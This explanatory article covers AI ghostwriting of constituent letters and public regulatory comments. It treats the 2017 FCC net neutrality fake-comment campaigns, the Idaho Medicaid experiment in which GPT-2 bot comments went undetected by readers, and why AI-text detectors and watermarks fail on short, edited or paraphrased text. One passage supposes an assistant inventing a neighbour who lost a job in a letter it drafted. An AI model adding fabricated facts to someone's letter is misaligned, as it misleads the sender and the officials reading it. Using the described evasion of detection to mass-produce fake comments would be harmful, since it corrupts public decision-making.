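# AI ghostwriting of constituent letters and public regulatory comments

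## What letters and comments tell officials, and what AI drafting changes

AI ghostwriting is the use of an AI system to draft text that a person then sends under their own name. In politics, the system is usually an assistant, a general-purpose chatbot or agent that carries out a user's requests, and the text is usually a constituent letter or a public comment. Constituents send letters, now mostly emails and web forms, to the elected officials who represent them. Public comments go to a government agency that has proposed a regulation. Officials treat both as evidence of what people want, and sometimes of facts about a town or trade that nobody in the office knew. The quality of that evidence has always depended partly on who wrote the message and how much effort they put in, and both are hard to see when people use an assistant.

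### Comments on proposed rules

Congress passes statutes, but federal agencies write much of the binding detail, and the Administrative Procedure Act governs how they go about it. The usual route is notice-and-comment rulemaking. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, breaks it into four steps in *Tax Regulations* (2026):

1. The agency publishes a notice of the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
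2. It gives interested persons an opportunity to comment.
3. It issues a final rule that includes its response to the comments.
4. It publishes that final rule at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

Under the *Administrative Procedure Act*, commenters may send "data, views, or arguments". Most do so through Regulations.gov, and the agency keeps their comments in a public file called the docket. Agencies can skip this procedure for some rules, including military and foreign-affairs rules and those for which they find good cause to do without comment.

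Public comments have force because the agency must consider the relevant matter in them and respond to the significant points, and a court can later review whether it did. The agency does not have to change anything to suit a commenter. A bare "I oppose this" gives it very little to respond to. *What Makes an Effective Public Comment* (2025), a guide for the public from the nonprofit Protect Democracy, therefore recommends specific, substantive comments. Tax officials told GAO that they must address every unique comment, whether or not AI wrote it, and that their legal obligations stay the same however many arrive.

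Commenting is closer to giving evidence than to casting a ballot. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tips for Submitting Effective Comments* says "The comment process is not a vote" and adds that one well-supported comment often has more influence than a thousand form letters. Brookings' 2023 essay *Robotic rulemaking* explains that the laws behind most rules do not call on agencies to follow public opinion, and often do not let them, and that the people who comment are far from a representative sample of the public. Agencies seem to treat comments accordingly. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns* found that the Environmental Protection Agency referred to groups' own comments 14 times and to comments from organised campaigns three times.

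Volume can still matter politically. Most dockets draw few comments: of ten proposed tax rules that GAO picked at random, four drew five comments or fewer, and only one drew more than 200, with 11,050. Organisers know that a docket with a million comments is therefore newsworthy. Grist's *The public comment process is where bureaucracy and democracy get a room* describes the Sierra Club, an environmental group, rolling wheelbarrows of comment cards into a press conference. *Public Pressure*, by the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord, matched millions of comments to the campaigns behind them and found that public interest organisations had mobilised most of the comments, usually to draw a wider public into a dispute. Astroturfing, an organised campaign made to look like spontaneous public opinion, accounted for a much smaller share.

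People disagree about whether agencies should give such numbers any weight. Danielle Schulkin, an attorney at the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, describes the debate within ACUS in *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (The Regulatory Review, 2021). Some participants wanted to discourage mass campaigns. Others thought the campaigns carried information about public values or how readily people would comply with a rule.

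### Letters to legislators

No law like the Administrative Procedure Act governs a legislator's mail, but offices answer it because they want to stay on good terms with voters. Staff check that the sender lives in the district, log the message by topic, match it to an existing reply or draft a new one, and compile the totals into a mail report for senior staff and often the member. Faunalytics' *Communicating With U.S. Legislators* found that many state legislators' offices discard mail from outside the district.

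Replies to constituents are less individual than senders may think. The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that studies and trains congressional offices, advises them in *Addressing Common Mail Issues* to group campaigns by broad policy area and write one good response for each. Its *Summary of Constituent Correspondence Tactics* puts the share of mail that gets a fairly generic letter at about 70 percent. Claire Abernathy argues in *Managing constituent correspondence* that what an office learns from its mail depends heavily on how it files it. If the log records only a topic and a position, the rest of the letter's content doesn't reach anyone who relies on the log.

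Congressional staff have rated personal messages as more likely than form messages to influence a member. For *Perceptions of Citizen Advocacy on Capitol Hill* (2011), the foundation surveyed 260 congressional staff and asked 194 of them what might influence a member who was undecided on an issue. Of those 194, 88 percent said individualised emails would have at least some influence, and 51 percent said the same of form emails. Only 19 percent expected individualised emails to have "a lot" of influence, and 1 percent expected that of form emails. In a 2015 survey that Fitch, Goldschmidt and Cooper report in *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017), the shares expecting at least some influence were similar, at 92 percent for individualised emails and 56 percent for form emails.

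These figures reflect staff members' opinions of their own bosses, and people who work for a politician have reason to say that the politician listens. That bias should inflate the percentages for both kinds of letter, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages themselves. LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress* cites investigations that found little evidence of any coherent path from constituent mail to policy decisions.

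The ranking also reflects what members find useful in a letter. According to Fitch and colleagues, they want four things: what the constituent wants done, why, how it would affect the local area, and the writer's personal connection to the matter. A form letter can supply the first and perhaps the second. Staff also distrust form mail. In the 2010 survey, 53 percent agreed that most campaigns of identical messages go out without the constituent's knowledge or approval, and in 2015, 47 percent still did.

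*Advocacy Organizations Are Focusing on Ease and Efficiency When Lobbying Congress* estimates that form mail makes up 70 to 90 percent of the mail members of Congress receive. It seldom changes minds, but staff use its volume to decide which issues deserve attention, so organisations have a reason to send more.

### Drafting help before AI

People have long had help with much of this mail. The crudest kind is forgery. Schulkin cites Shakespeare's Cassius, who fakes letters from several citizens to persuade Brutus that Rome supports him. The honest kinds include petitions, where many people sign one text, and form letters or postcards, where each person sends a copy. A Forest Service analyst told Grist that one rule on roadless forests drew nearly a million postcards in its early years. Such campaigns had to pay for paper and stamps. The internet removed most of that cost, and advocacy platforms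 (software that organisations use to recruit supporters and send messages in the supporters' names) let people send a form letter with a click.

Companies and trade groups pay lawyers and consultants to write their comments. The Regulatory Review's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* uses that fact to defend form letters, arguing that individuals may likewise use a campaign's wording as long as the comment conveys their own views. Congressional offices and advocacy groups have had a similar dispute. In the Center for Effective Government's *Study Points to Improvements in Communication With Congress in Digital Age*, a Senate chief of staff wants to know who organised a letter, because a health-care message from a seniors' group calls for a different reply than one from an insurance company. Advocacy groups answered that a citizen who bothers to send a letter is concerned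 about the issue, whoever wrote it.

Before AI drafting, officials could learn something about a letter's origin from its wording alone. Identical text meant a campaign, while a rambling page about one particular culvert meant that somebody had sat down and written it. AI drafting breaks that connection, because a letter full of reasons and local colour now takes about as little effort as a click. The Brookings essay gives a sample request to write to the Consumer Product Safety Commission in support of its fireworks rule because fireworks can traumatise small children and pets. It also reports that ChatGPT, when asked for an objection to a Labor Department proposal, produced something comparable to a campaign letter, and wrote a supportive version as soon as it was asked for one. Services built for letter-writing now do this too. Resistbot's *Write to Your Elected Officials in Minutes* advertises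 40 million letters sent and shows the service turning a user-supplied news article into a finished letter.

AI drafting first affects how agencies sort comments. Their software groups comments with similar text so that staff can deal with ten thousand copies at once, but tax officials told GAO that AI writes a different comment for each person even when they are all making the same point. A Brookings paper warns of a "pooling equilibrium", a game theory term it uses for the case in which officials can no longer tell sincere comments from malicious ones and so discount them all. The law does not allow an agency to throw out every comment for that reason, but it places no such limit on a legislator's office.

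AI drafting can also help people who have a view but lack confidence in their writing, roughly as a hired consultant helps a trade group. *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (Neblo, 2025), testimony to Congress based on a survey of 1,001 adults, estimates that about one in seven eligible citizens contacted their representative in the past year. In the survey, 22 percent said they had, but people overstate their civic participation. More than 47 percent found contacting an office too difficult or time-consuming, and people with degrees were more likely to report having done it. An assistant does not address the other obstacle Neblo found, which is that more than 40 percent of those who had not written believed that members do not care. They may well turn out to be right if offices receive several times more mail.

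### The ACUS categories

The standard vocabulary for problem comments comes from a research report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021). It has three categories:

- Mass comments arrive in far greater numbers than an agency usually gets. The report concentrates on campaigns in which organisations orchestrate identical or nearly identical submissions.
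- Computer-generated comments come from software instead of people.
- Falsely attributed comments (the report's word is "malattributed") carry the name of someone who did not submit them. The term also covers names that belong to nobody.

A single docket can contain mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments, as the Federal Communications Commission's did in 2017 when it took comments on net neutrality. But a comment can fit one of these categories without fitting the others. If a birdwatching club writes one paragraph about wetlands and 4,000 members read it and press send, those are mass comments, and nobody has done anything wrong. If a lobbyist types a single letter by hand and signs it with a dead person's name, that comment is falsely attributed but neither mass nor computer-generated. If a contractor buys a list of 50,000 names and has a language model write a different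 letter for each, the comments are computer-generated and falsely attributed, but a search for near-identical text could miss them despite their number.

The middle category is the most outdated. The report defines it as comments that software both writes and submits in place of people. A retired electrician who asks an AI assistant for a comment on a wiring rule, reads it and submits it meets only the first half of that definition. GAO notes that the definition predates public access to AI writing aids, and a bill now before Congress would supply another.

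*Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022) concluded that such comments were not a crisis for rulemaking and did not generally undermine its integrity. Agencies look for information rather than counting votes, so large numbers of fake opinions should not mislead them much. That reasoning was sound for the fakes of the time, which mostly just stated a preference, but it is weaker for a fake that includes plausible data and a life story.

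### Four questions to ask of any message

Since the categories sort messages by how they look in bulk, they are not much use for judging a single letter. Four questions do better:

1. Who wrote the words? It may be the sender, an organisation, a paid writer, software, or some mixture.
2. Did the named person agree to send them? Joining a mailing list, or once ticking a box to "take action", is not obviously agreement to this text.
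3. Does the text have fidelity? That is, does it state what the person signing it thinks and knows, and are its facts true?
4. What does the recipient know about how the message came about?

Another invented letter objects to a cut in a bus route because the change would add forty minutes to the writer's trip to a dialysis clinic. In the first version, a patient explains this to an AI assistant, reads the draft, corrects the name of the clinic and sends the letter to her state senator. In the second, a consultant's software composes the same letter and signs it with her name, taken from a voter file. The answers to the first and fourth questions are the same in both versions, since software wrote nearly all the words and the senator's staff don't know it. The answer to the second question differs, because she agreed to send the first letter but has never heard of the second, which is a forgery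 even if it matches her opinion and medical history.

However, a letter can express its sender's view and still contain false details. For example, the assistant in the first version might have invented a neighbour who lost a job over the bus cut, because letters of this kind often include one, and the patient might have skimmed the draft and sent it.

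## The fake comments on net neutrality in 2017

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers must treat all data alike and may not block it, slow it down or sell faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted net neutrality rules in 2015 by regulating broadband under Title II of the Communications Act, which covers common carriers such as telephone companies. In 2017, under Chairman Ajit Pai, the FCC proposed repealing the rules. The docket was open from April 27 to August 30 and received about 22 million comments, more than five times as many as the FCC had received on the subject in 2014.

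Most of the public comments on net neutrality in 2017 were fake. Investigators for New York Attorney General Letitia James counted nearly 18 million fakes in a May 2021 report subtitled *How U.S. Companies & Partisans Hack Democracy to Undermine Your Voice*. Arbel's *New York Attorney General* (2021) covered the findings for the Associated Press. More than 8.5 million of the fakes supported repealing the net neutrality rules and came from a campaign that the broadband industry paid for. More than 7.7 million opposed the repeal and came from one 19-year-old student in California. The investigators could not trace another 1.6 million that opposed it, many of which gave addresses outside the United States. The remaining comments, roughly four million, may have been genuine. That is about the total number submitted on net neutrality in 2014.

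### Purchased names and claimed consent

Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on its 8.5 million comments, or about 50 cents each. According to internal documents that Arbel describes, the group aimed to create an appearance of "widespread grassroots support" that would give Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. To find signatories, the campaign used lead generators, firms that collect and sell people's names and contact details.

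The plan was a fairly ordinary mass comment campaign in which lead generators would run advertisements, offer gift cards or sweepstakes entries, and sign up people who agreed to send a comment. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that nearly every firm hired to do this made up the responses instead.

BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* follows one chain of contractors through the investigators' findings:

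1. Broadband for America hired a political consultancy, which hired another company, which hired a small digital advertising firm in California. The Attorney General's 2021 report left the firm unnamed, but BuzzFeed's reporters had already identified it as LCX Digital.
2. LCX offered to place advertisements across the web and to collect names, contact details and each person's consent to a comment.
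3. It then claimed that more than 1.5 million people had agreed.
4. None of them had. LCX had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from records that someone had stolen in a data breach and dumped online in 2016. For most of the rest it reused details that it had supplied a year earlier for a different FCC proceeding.

The companies further up the chain didn't have to forge anything themselves, because each could take its supplier's word that the consent existed. The investigators concluded that the campaign's organisers had ignored red flags and hidden the industry's involvement. They found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", and so did not find that the companies had broken New York law, though Law&Crime quotes the investigators as saying that the conduct "raises serious concerns". This doesn't clear the funders, because a client can easily avoid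 direct knowledge when there are two or three companies between it and the firm that supplies the names.

The Attorney General therefore settled with the contractors, in two rounds. Insurance Journal gives the figures for each:

| Firm | Fake comments or responses for the net neutrality campaign | Year | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | about 4.8 million | 2021 | more than $4.4 million, together with the next two |
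| React2Media | about 329,000 | 2021 | see Fluent |
| Opt-Intelligence | more than 250,000 | 2021 | see Fluent |
| LCX | 1.5 million | 2023 | $500,000 |
| Lead ID | 1.5 million | 2023 | $30,000 |
| Ifficient | more than 840,000, from lead generators it had hired | 2023 | $85,000 |

The payments total a little over $5 million, more than the industry spent on the comments. They varied widely, and Lead ID's came to two cents for each person whose response it fabricated. The 2021 agreements also required the three firms to change how they run advocacy campaigns.

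Several of these firms had done the same for other clients. The investigators found more than a million fake comments in other rulemakings, including about 900,000 to the Environmental Protection Agency and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management for which LCX had fabricated the responses. They also found more than 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions to federal and state officials. The net neutrality campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress.

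### One student and thousands of invented people

The 19-year-old, a college student according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*, did not need contractors. The 7.7 million comments averaged about 60,000 a day over the whole comment period, more than anyone could submit without a script.

An FCC count from November 2017, quoted in Next TV's *FFTF, Pew Spar Over FCC Net Neutrality Docket Analysis*, illustrates the method. The agency had found 7,568,949 copies of a single sentence supporting strong rules under Title II without giving reasons. They carried only 50,508 distinct names and street addresses. Nearly all came from 45,001 supposed individuals with email addresses from fakemailgenerator.com, a disposable email site, so each had apparently sent the sentence about 168 times on average. The FCC did not say who was responsible, and the Attorney General's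 findings came more than three years later. But the number of comments, their support for the rules and the fictitious addresses make it very likely that the student submitted them.

Both operations produced falsely attributed comments, but they did different kinds of harm. The lead generators filed comments under the names of real people, who could appear to support a policy they had never thought about. Stanford CIS's *Filtering Out the Bots* (2018) reports that the names misused in the docket included those of journalists, senators and the dead. The student's personas were not real people, so his comments harmed the docket and the genuine supporters of net neutrality who had also commented.

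### How duplicate text exposed the campaigns

People outside government had noticed much of this during the proceeding because the texts repeated. For the Pew Research Center study *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* (2017), Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor downloaded 21.7 million comments and compared them using cosine similarity, which scores two texts based on counts of what each contains. Texts with the same contents in the same proportions score 1, and texts with nothing in common score 0. The researchers treated comments that scored 0.95 or more as the same comment.

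By that measure only 6 percent of the comments were unique. Seven texts made up 38 percent of the total, and six of the seven opposed the rules. Pew's seven texts do not include the student's sentence, even though it was by far the most common text in the docket by the FCC's count. Adding it would bring the top eight texts to about 73 percent of the total.

Timing was another clue. On nine occasions the FCC's system logged more than 75,000 comments in the same second, and the largest batch, on July 19, contained 475,482.

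Neither sign proves fraud, because an organisation that collects real signatures and uploads them together would leave the same trace. Almost all the comments in the July 19 batch were variations on a text from battleforthenet.com, where supporters of the rules could fill in a form. Fight for the Future, an advocacy group that supported the rules, complained that Pew had lumped legitimate campaigning together with manipulation. In *Our Response to Concerns Raised About Our Analysis*, Rainie corrected two factual errors and replied that Pew had never questioned the validity of bulk filing.

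Techdirt (2017) describes two surveys that asked people whether they had submitted the comments filed under their names. The Wall Street Journal contacted 2,757 people named as commenters, and 72 percent said they had not posted the comment. Startup Policy Lab put the same question to a random sample of 450,000 commenters. Among those who replied, 88 percent of the people whose addresses appeared on pro-repeal comments denied sending them, compared with 4 percent for anti-repeal comments.

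The survey method detects stolen identities but misses nearly all invented ones, because people who don't exist can't respond. The student's millions of comments would barely have affected the 4 percent figure, so it doesn't show that the pro-neutrality comments were genuine.

### Why the duplicate test weakens when the wording varies

Some campaigns in the docket had already tried to avoid sending identical comments. Hitlin and colleagues found no two exactly alike in one batch of 86,237 comments, all logged in the same second on May 24. One comment praised a policy that had worked "supremely well for decades with both parties' backing", and another praised a system that had worked "fabulously smoothly for decades with bipartisan approval".

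The data scientist Jeff Kao found a much larger example, which he described in HackerNoon (2017). He removed exact duplicates, which reduced more than 22 million comments to 2,955,182 distinct texts. He then averaged the word vectors in each text (lists of numbers that are close together for words with similar meanings) and used software to group texts with similar averages. Fewer than 800,000 comments remained outside any group. The largest group on the pro-repeal side held 1.3 million comments, none of which appeared more than twice. All of them followed the same template, in which a program chose among synonyms for every phrase.

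A template like this can produce many letters from a few blanks because the choices multiply. *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2020) gives an example with six blanks. They offer three, two, four, five, three and four options, which makes 1,440 different letters. Another template had 419,904 combinations. The paper also points out that such a letter is not necessarily fraudulent if a real person chooses the words and signs their real name.

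The proportion of "unique" comments depends heavily on how much difference a method tolerates. Exact matching left about 13 percent of the docket looking unique, Pew's threshold left 6 percent, and grouping by meaning left less than 4. Looser methods catch more disguised copies, but they can also group comments from honest people who agree with each other, because those comments have similar meanings too. Kao could be confident about the 1.3 million comments because their sentences shared a structure. A language model can easily give every text its own structure, argument and anecdote, which makes forged comments look much like those of people who happen to agree.

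Stricter methods fail after smaller changes to the text. In one of Pew's examples, two short comments open with the same sentence, but one extra sentence in one of them lowers the pair's similarity score below 0.95. The Technology Policy Institute found that form letters became harder to identify between the 2014 and 2017 proceedings, and expected the trend to continue. An experiment involving an Idaho Medicaid proposal tested whether readers could spot AI-written comments by other signs. Asking the person named on a comment whether they submitted it works equally well however much the text varies.

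### Whether the fakes affected the decision

The FCC voted to repeal the net neutrality rules on December 14, 2017. In its final order, it wrote that it had not relied on comments "devoid of substance", including thousands of near-identical ones that only stated support or opposition. It refused to delay the vote over allegedly fake names and held that the law did not require it to verify anyone's identity. It also noted that it had earlier decided not to apply its false-statement rules to rulemakings because it feared "collateral wrangling" over who was telling the truth.

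Pai made the same argument in letters to senators that the FCC (2018) released. He wrote that the Commission does not decide by tallying comments and that false names "did not affect the Commission's actual decision-making". The FCC invited people who complained that someone had filed a comment in their name to file a statement saying so. Jessica Rosenworcel, a commissioner who opposed the repeal, accused the agency in *Statement of Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel on Federal Register Publication of Net Neutrality* (2018) of having "turned a blind eye" to fake comments and stolen identities.

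Rosenworcel's criticism of how the FCC treated its record seems fair, but Pai was probably right about the outcome. The Commission had proposed the repeal before most of the comments arrived, and the fakes on the two sides nearly cancelled out, with about 8.5 million for repeal and 9.3 million against. If the Commission had followed the comments that people wrote themselves, it would have kept the rules. Kao read a random sample of 1,000 comments from outside the groups and found only three that clearly favoured repeal. He disclosed that he had clerked for a commissioner who championed net neutrality, but the margin is too wide for his bias to explain.

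The fake comments distorted accounts of what the public wanted. Broadband for America commissioned a study of the docket, which showed 69.9 percent support for repeal, according to Next TV's *BFA Study*, after analysts excluded 7.75 million comments with fictitious email domains and 1.72 million from unverifiable foreign addresses. That share of the remaining comments is roughly 8.5 to 9 million, about as many as the investigators later traced to Broadband for America's own campaign. The campaign's comments carried the names of real people, so a filter for fictitious addresses would have let them through.

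Courts dealt with the fakes mainly in disputes over records. In 2018 a federal judge ordered the FCC to release the email addresses of people who had submitted bulk comments, according to a Justice Department summary of the case. In 2020 Judge Lorna Schofield ruled for The New York Times, which wanted technical data such as commenters' IP addresses. Common Dreams (2020) quotes her view that the notice-and-comment process has failed if genuine comment is "drowned out by a fraudulent facsimile". She was explaining why the public should see the data, and was not ruling on whether the repeal was valid. The appeals court that reviewed the repeal declined in 2019 to throw out the order as a whole (Justia, *Mozilla Corp. v. FCC*, 2019).

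### Forgery without a language model

The fakes differ from honest form letters on the second of the four questions. People who filled in the form at battleforthenet.com chose to send their comments, while the people in LCX's stolen records didn't know about the comments filed in their names. The first question, who wrote the words, doesn't separate the two, because somebody else wrote the text in both cases.

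Stating people's views accurately would not have fixed this, even for those of the 1.4 million who did dislike the 2015 rules. The student's personas were invented and had no opinions to represent. The FCC knew before the vote that the docket contained false names, but it could not tell from an individual comment whether the signatory existed or had agreed, and it had decided not to check.

None of the fake comments required a language model. LCX used a stolen list, the student used a script and disposable addresses, and whoever sent the 1.3 million varied comments needed little more than a table of synonyms. A rule that covered only AI-written text would not have stopped any of the 2017 forgeries. Consent is again the main dispute in later campaigns that used AI platforms in Southern California and Washington State.

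## The Idaho Medicaid experiment and the problem of detection

The 2017 campaigns left traces because their software could only copy or shuffle existing sentences. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* (2019), Max Weiss, then a senior at Harvard, tested what happens when a language model writes a new comment every time. According to the Harvard Gazette's *why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020), he had learned how much advocacy groups value the comment period and realised how easily a bot could flood it.

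Weiss chose a proposal about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Idaho wanted to make some recipients report that they were working. A state that wants to depart from the federal rules must ask the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) for a waiver, and CMS takes public comments on the request. These comments matter in a similar way to those in notice-and-comment rulemaking, though the process is different. Weiss notes that courts had already blocked similar waivers in three states after officials failed to consider commenters' objections.

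### A thousand comments from an old laptop

Weiss used the smallest version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in stages during 2019. He downloaded 18,896 comments on earlier waivers from 17 states, removed duplicates and repeated campaign phrases, and replaced the names of places and governors with Idaho's. He then trained GPT-2 further on these comments and used it to generate 179,034 different ones. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 that he found most coherent and relevant. He limited the samples to between 75 and 100 words because a longer text is more likely to show signs that a machine wrote it.

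A script opened the CMS comment form, pasted in one comment, clicked "Finish" and waited a random time before the next. After 897 comments the site stopped accepting connections from the laptop's internet address, so the script sent the other 104 through addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt. Submitting them all took a little over four days in late October 2019, and Weiss estimated that repeating it would cost under $100. CMS's site accepted all 1,001 comments, which made up 55.3 percent of the 1,810 in the docket.

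Weiss then recruited readers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and kept the 108 who correctly sorted at least five of six easy examples. Each judged 20 comments drawn from a pool of 50 by the bot and 50 by other commenters. They were right 49.63 percent of the time, no better than chance. They attributed 31 percent of the bot's comments and 33 percent of the others to a bot. Some of what they took for signs of software was probably human sloppiness, such as writing "Medicare" for "Medicaid" or leaving "[Insert Comment Here]" in from a campaign template. None of the readers who saw a bot comment beginning "As a physician and health educator" suspected that a bot wrote it.

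These readers were not agency staff. They spent about 13.5 seconds on each comment and saw none of the submission times or internet addresses that might have revealed the bot. Weiss had also thrown out the worse half of the output he read. That filtering matters much less now than it did in 2019, because current assistants write coherent comments without it.

The experiment could not show any effect on the waiver decision, because Weiss withdrew the comments before CMS decided. On November 4, the first business day after the comment period closed, he told CMS what he had done and gave it a list of his submissions. He had ended each comment with one of ten three-character tags so that CMS could check the list. CMS supported removing the comments from consideration.

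The comments could still have had an effect. An agency that doesn't count votes can ignore a thousand bare opinions, but some of these comments gave what looked like firsthand accounts. In one, a supposed social worker with over 35 years of experience in Idaho described families whose medications had stopped. That would have been relevant evidence if it were true.

### Testing on a live docket

To limit the harm he might do, Weiss submitted only about a thousand of his 179,000 comments, spaced them out to avoid overloading the site, and did not publish his script. But CMS learned of the test only afterwards. For more than a week, anyone who downloaded the docket would have found invented patients and clinicians among the real ones, and by the end most of the commenters were invented. The fake comments also leaned against work requirements, because GPT-2 had been trained on earlier comments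 that mostly opposed them.

Half of the experiment did not need a live docket, since the readers could have judged comments that nobody had submitted. Weiss needed the site only to test whether it would accept a thousand comments from a script. He could have asked CMS for permission first, as professional security testers usually do. An agency might refuse, or watch its site more closely than usual, and then the public would learn little about its ordinary defences. Weiss makes a related argument against criminal penalties for bot submissions, which he thinks would deter researchers while motivated actors ran almost no risk of being caught. That is a decent reason not to prosecute such tests, but a weaker one for not telling two or three CMS officials beforehand.

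A smaller test in 2026 raised the same issue. When someone attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov, the form let them state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the docket's public count. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe raising the count on a Bureau of Land Management docket from 310 to over a million by the next day. The agency that runs the site removed the question that September, though Marcum and Haddad don't know whether their post was the reason. Their test also put false information on a live docket, but an agency can ignore one inflated number much more easily than a thousand invented comments.

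### How detectors and watermarks work

Tax officials have no way to identify AI text. Some other agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026).

Detectors generally score a text and flag it if the score passes a threshold. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) sorts them into three families. The simplest use a language model to measure how predictable each word is from the words before it, because AI text tends to be more predictable than human writing. "Zero-shot" detectors refine this idea. Binoculars, for example, compares how predictable the text is to two different models. Classifiers, the third family, learn from a large collection of texts labelled as human or AI, much as a spam filter learns from labelled email.

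Short texts are difficult because a score of the first two kinds is roughly an average over tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The fewer tokens there are, the more the average varies by chance. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, work out what this does to a threshold that someone has set on longer passages. Suppose a detector wrongly flags a proportion α of human passages that are n₀ tokens long. On human passages of n tokens it will wrongly flag

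$$1 - \Phi\left(z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{n/n_0}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the number of standard deviations between the average human score and the threshold. For a false-positive rate of 1 percent, z is about 2.33. At a quarter of the original length the square root is one half, which leaves the threshold only 1.16 standard deviations away, and the rate rises to 12.2 percent.

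The formula assumes that the average human score is the same at every length. This holds for Binoculars, and a threshold meant to wrongly flag 5 percent of human passages at 200 tokens flagged 29.4 percent at 10 tokens. The assumption fails for a simpler detector based on log-likelihood, which gives human passages lower scores as they get shorter. That detector wrongly flagged only 1 percent of human passages at 10 tokens, but it also caught hardly any AI text at that length.

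Setting a separate threshold for each length fixes the false positives but does not make the detector better at finding AI text. With false positives held to about 5 percent, Binoculars, the best of the three detectors Janga and Zhan tried, caught 59 percent of AI passages at 200 tokens and 22 percent at 50. Many comments are in this range. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of federal dockets on AI, set aside 2,024 form comments because they were under two pages long. Their median length was 113 words, or perhaps 150 tokens.

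A watermark relies on the company that runs the model. In the "green list" design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two parts at every step, and the model chooses tokens from the green part more often than it otherwise would. Anyone with the key can count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, a 100-token text by a human should contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 5, so 65 or more would occur by chance well under 1 percent of the time. A 25-token text would need 20 green tokens, or 80 percent instead of 65, for similar confidence.

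Watermark detectors have an advantage over other detectors because their false-positive rate is calculated mathematically and doesn't depend on which human texts were tested. But short texts remain a problem, and Janga and Zhan relay a warning that the usual approximation may fail on them for SynthID-Text, Google's watermark. Watermarks also identify only the output of models whose operators apply them, and paraphrasing can weaken them.

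### Edited text and non-native writers

Park and colleagues tested whether detectors respond to AI or just to style. They used 135,389 academic documents by non-native English speakers, each in two versions, before and after editing by a human professional. They could treat every flag on the documents from 2018 to 2022 as an error, because ChatGPT was not yet in wide use. Thirteen detectors in their default settings had false-positive rates from 0 to 100 percent. Binoculars flagged almost nothing, while the four simplest detectors flagged practically everything. Human editing alone lowered the rate for one classifier, MAGE, from 16.7 to 7.6 percent, and raised it for a zero-shot detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2 to 31.6 percent.

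Concern about non-native writers goes back to a 2023 study of seven detectors, which *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) summarises. One detector flagged nearly 98 percent of English-test essays by Chinese students as AI-generated. Turnitin, which sells a detector, later reported that the gap between native and non-native writers was significant only in texts of under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The gap could still affect someone who sends an agency a 113-word comment.

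The leading commercial detectors do better on text that people wrote alone. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found low false-positive rates for both GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT. When the researchers also counted essays labelled "mixed" as AI, Pangram's rate was much higher and GPTZero's rose only a little. GPTZero's rose about tenfold when they accepted less confident labels as well. The two products also disagree with each other. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero classed as human 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI.

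A person who writes a rough comment and asks an assistant to tidy it would probably produce mixed text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that even light AI editing raised the Pangram scores of many human-written abstracts. It also found that Pangram missed more than 96 percent of AI text disguised with commercial rewriting software. A screening system with these properties would catch a person who wanted help with grammar more easily than a contractor trying to evade it.

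Staff might look at content instead of style. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, asked language models for feedback on proposed rules and compared it with the comments people had sent. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' feedback matched human comments. The models' feedback tended to be general, with few citations and little lived experience. But a user can supply those details, and GPT-2 made them up in Weiss's experiment.

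### How much civic writing involves AI

Few people have directly measured AI text in public comments. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, a post that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote from the work of the institute's researchers, covers 144 comments in two FCC proceedings. The AI detector Pangram classed 131 as fully human and two as fully AI. In a mixed filing from the satellite company Embratel, the opening sections on its own business scored 4 percent or less for AI text, while most of the later, more formulaic sections scored above 50 percent. The comments came mainly from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, so the result is weak evidence of what individuals send.

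Estimates of AI use by individuals come from related kinds of writing, and they are higher. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 17.7 percent of the text in complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was AI-assisted in August 2024, against a false-positive baseline of 1.5 percent. The method estimates the proportion across the whole body of text without classifying individual complaints. The share was slightly higher in areas with fewer graduates, which fits the idea that people use AI when they find formal writing hard.

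Courts and petition sites show a similar pattern:

- Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, estimates that AI drafting shows in 13.9 percent of recent federal complaints by people without lawyers, leaving out those on standard forms and after subtracting the rate from before generative AI.
- Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined from Santa Clara, California. One detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same set, depending on its settings.
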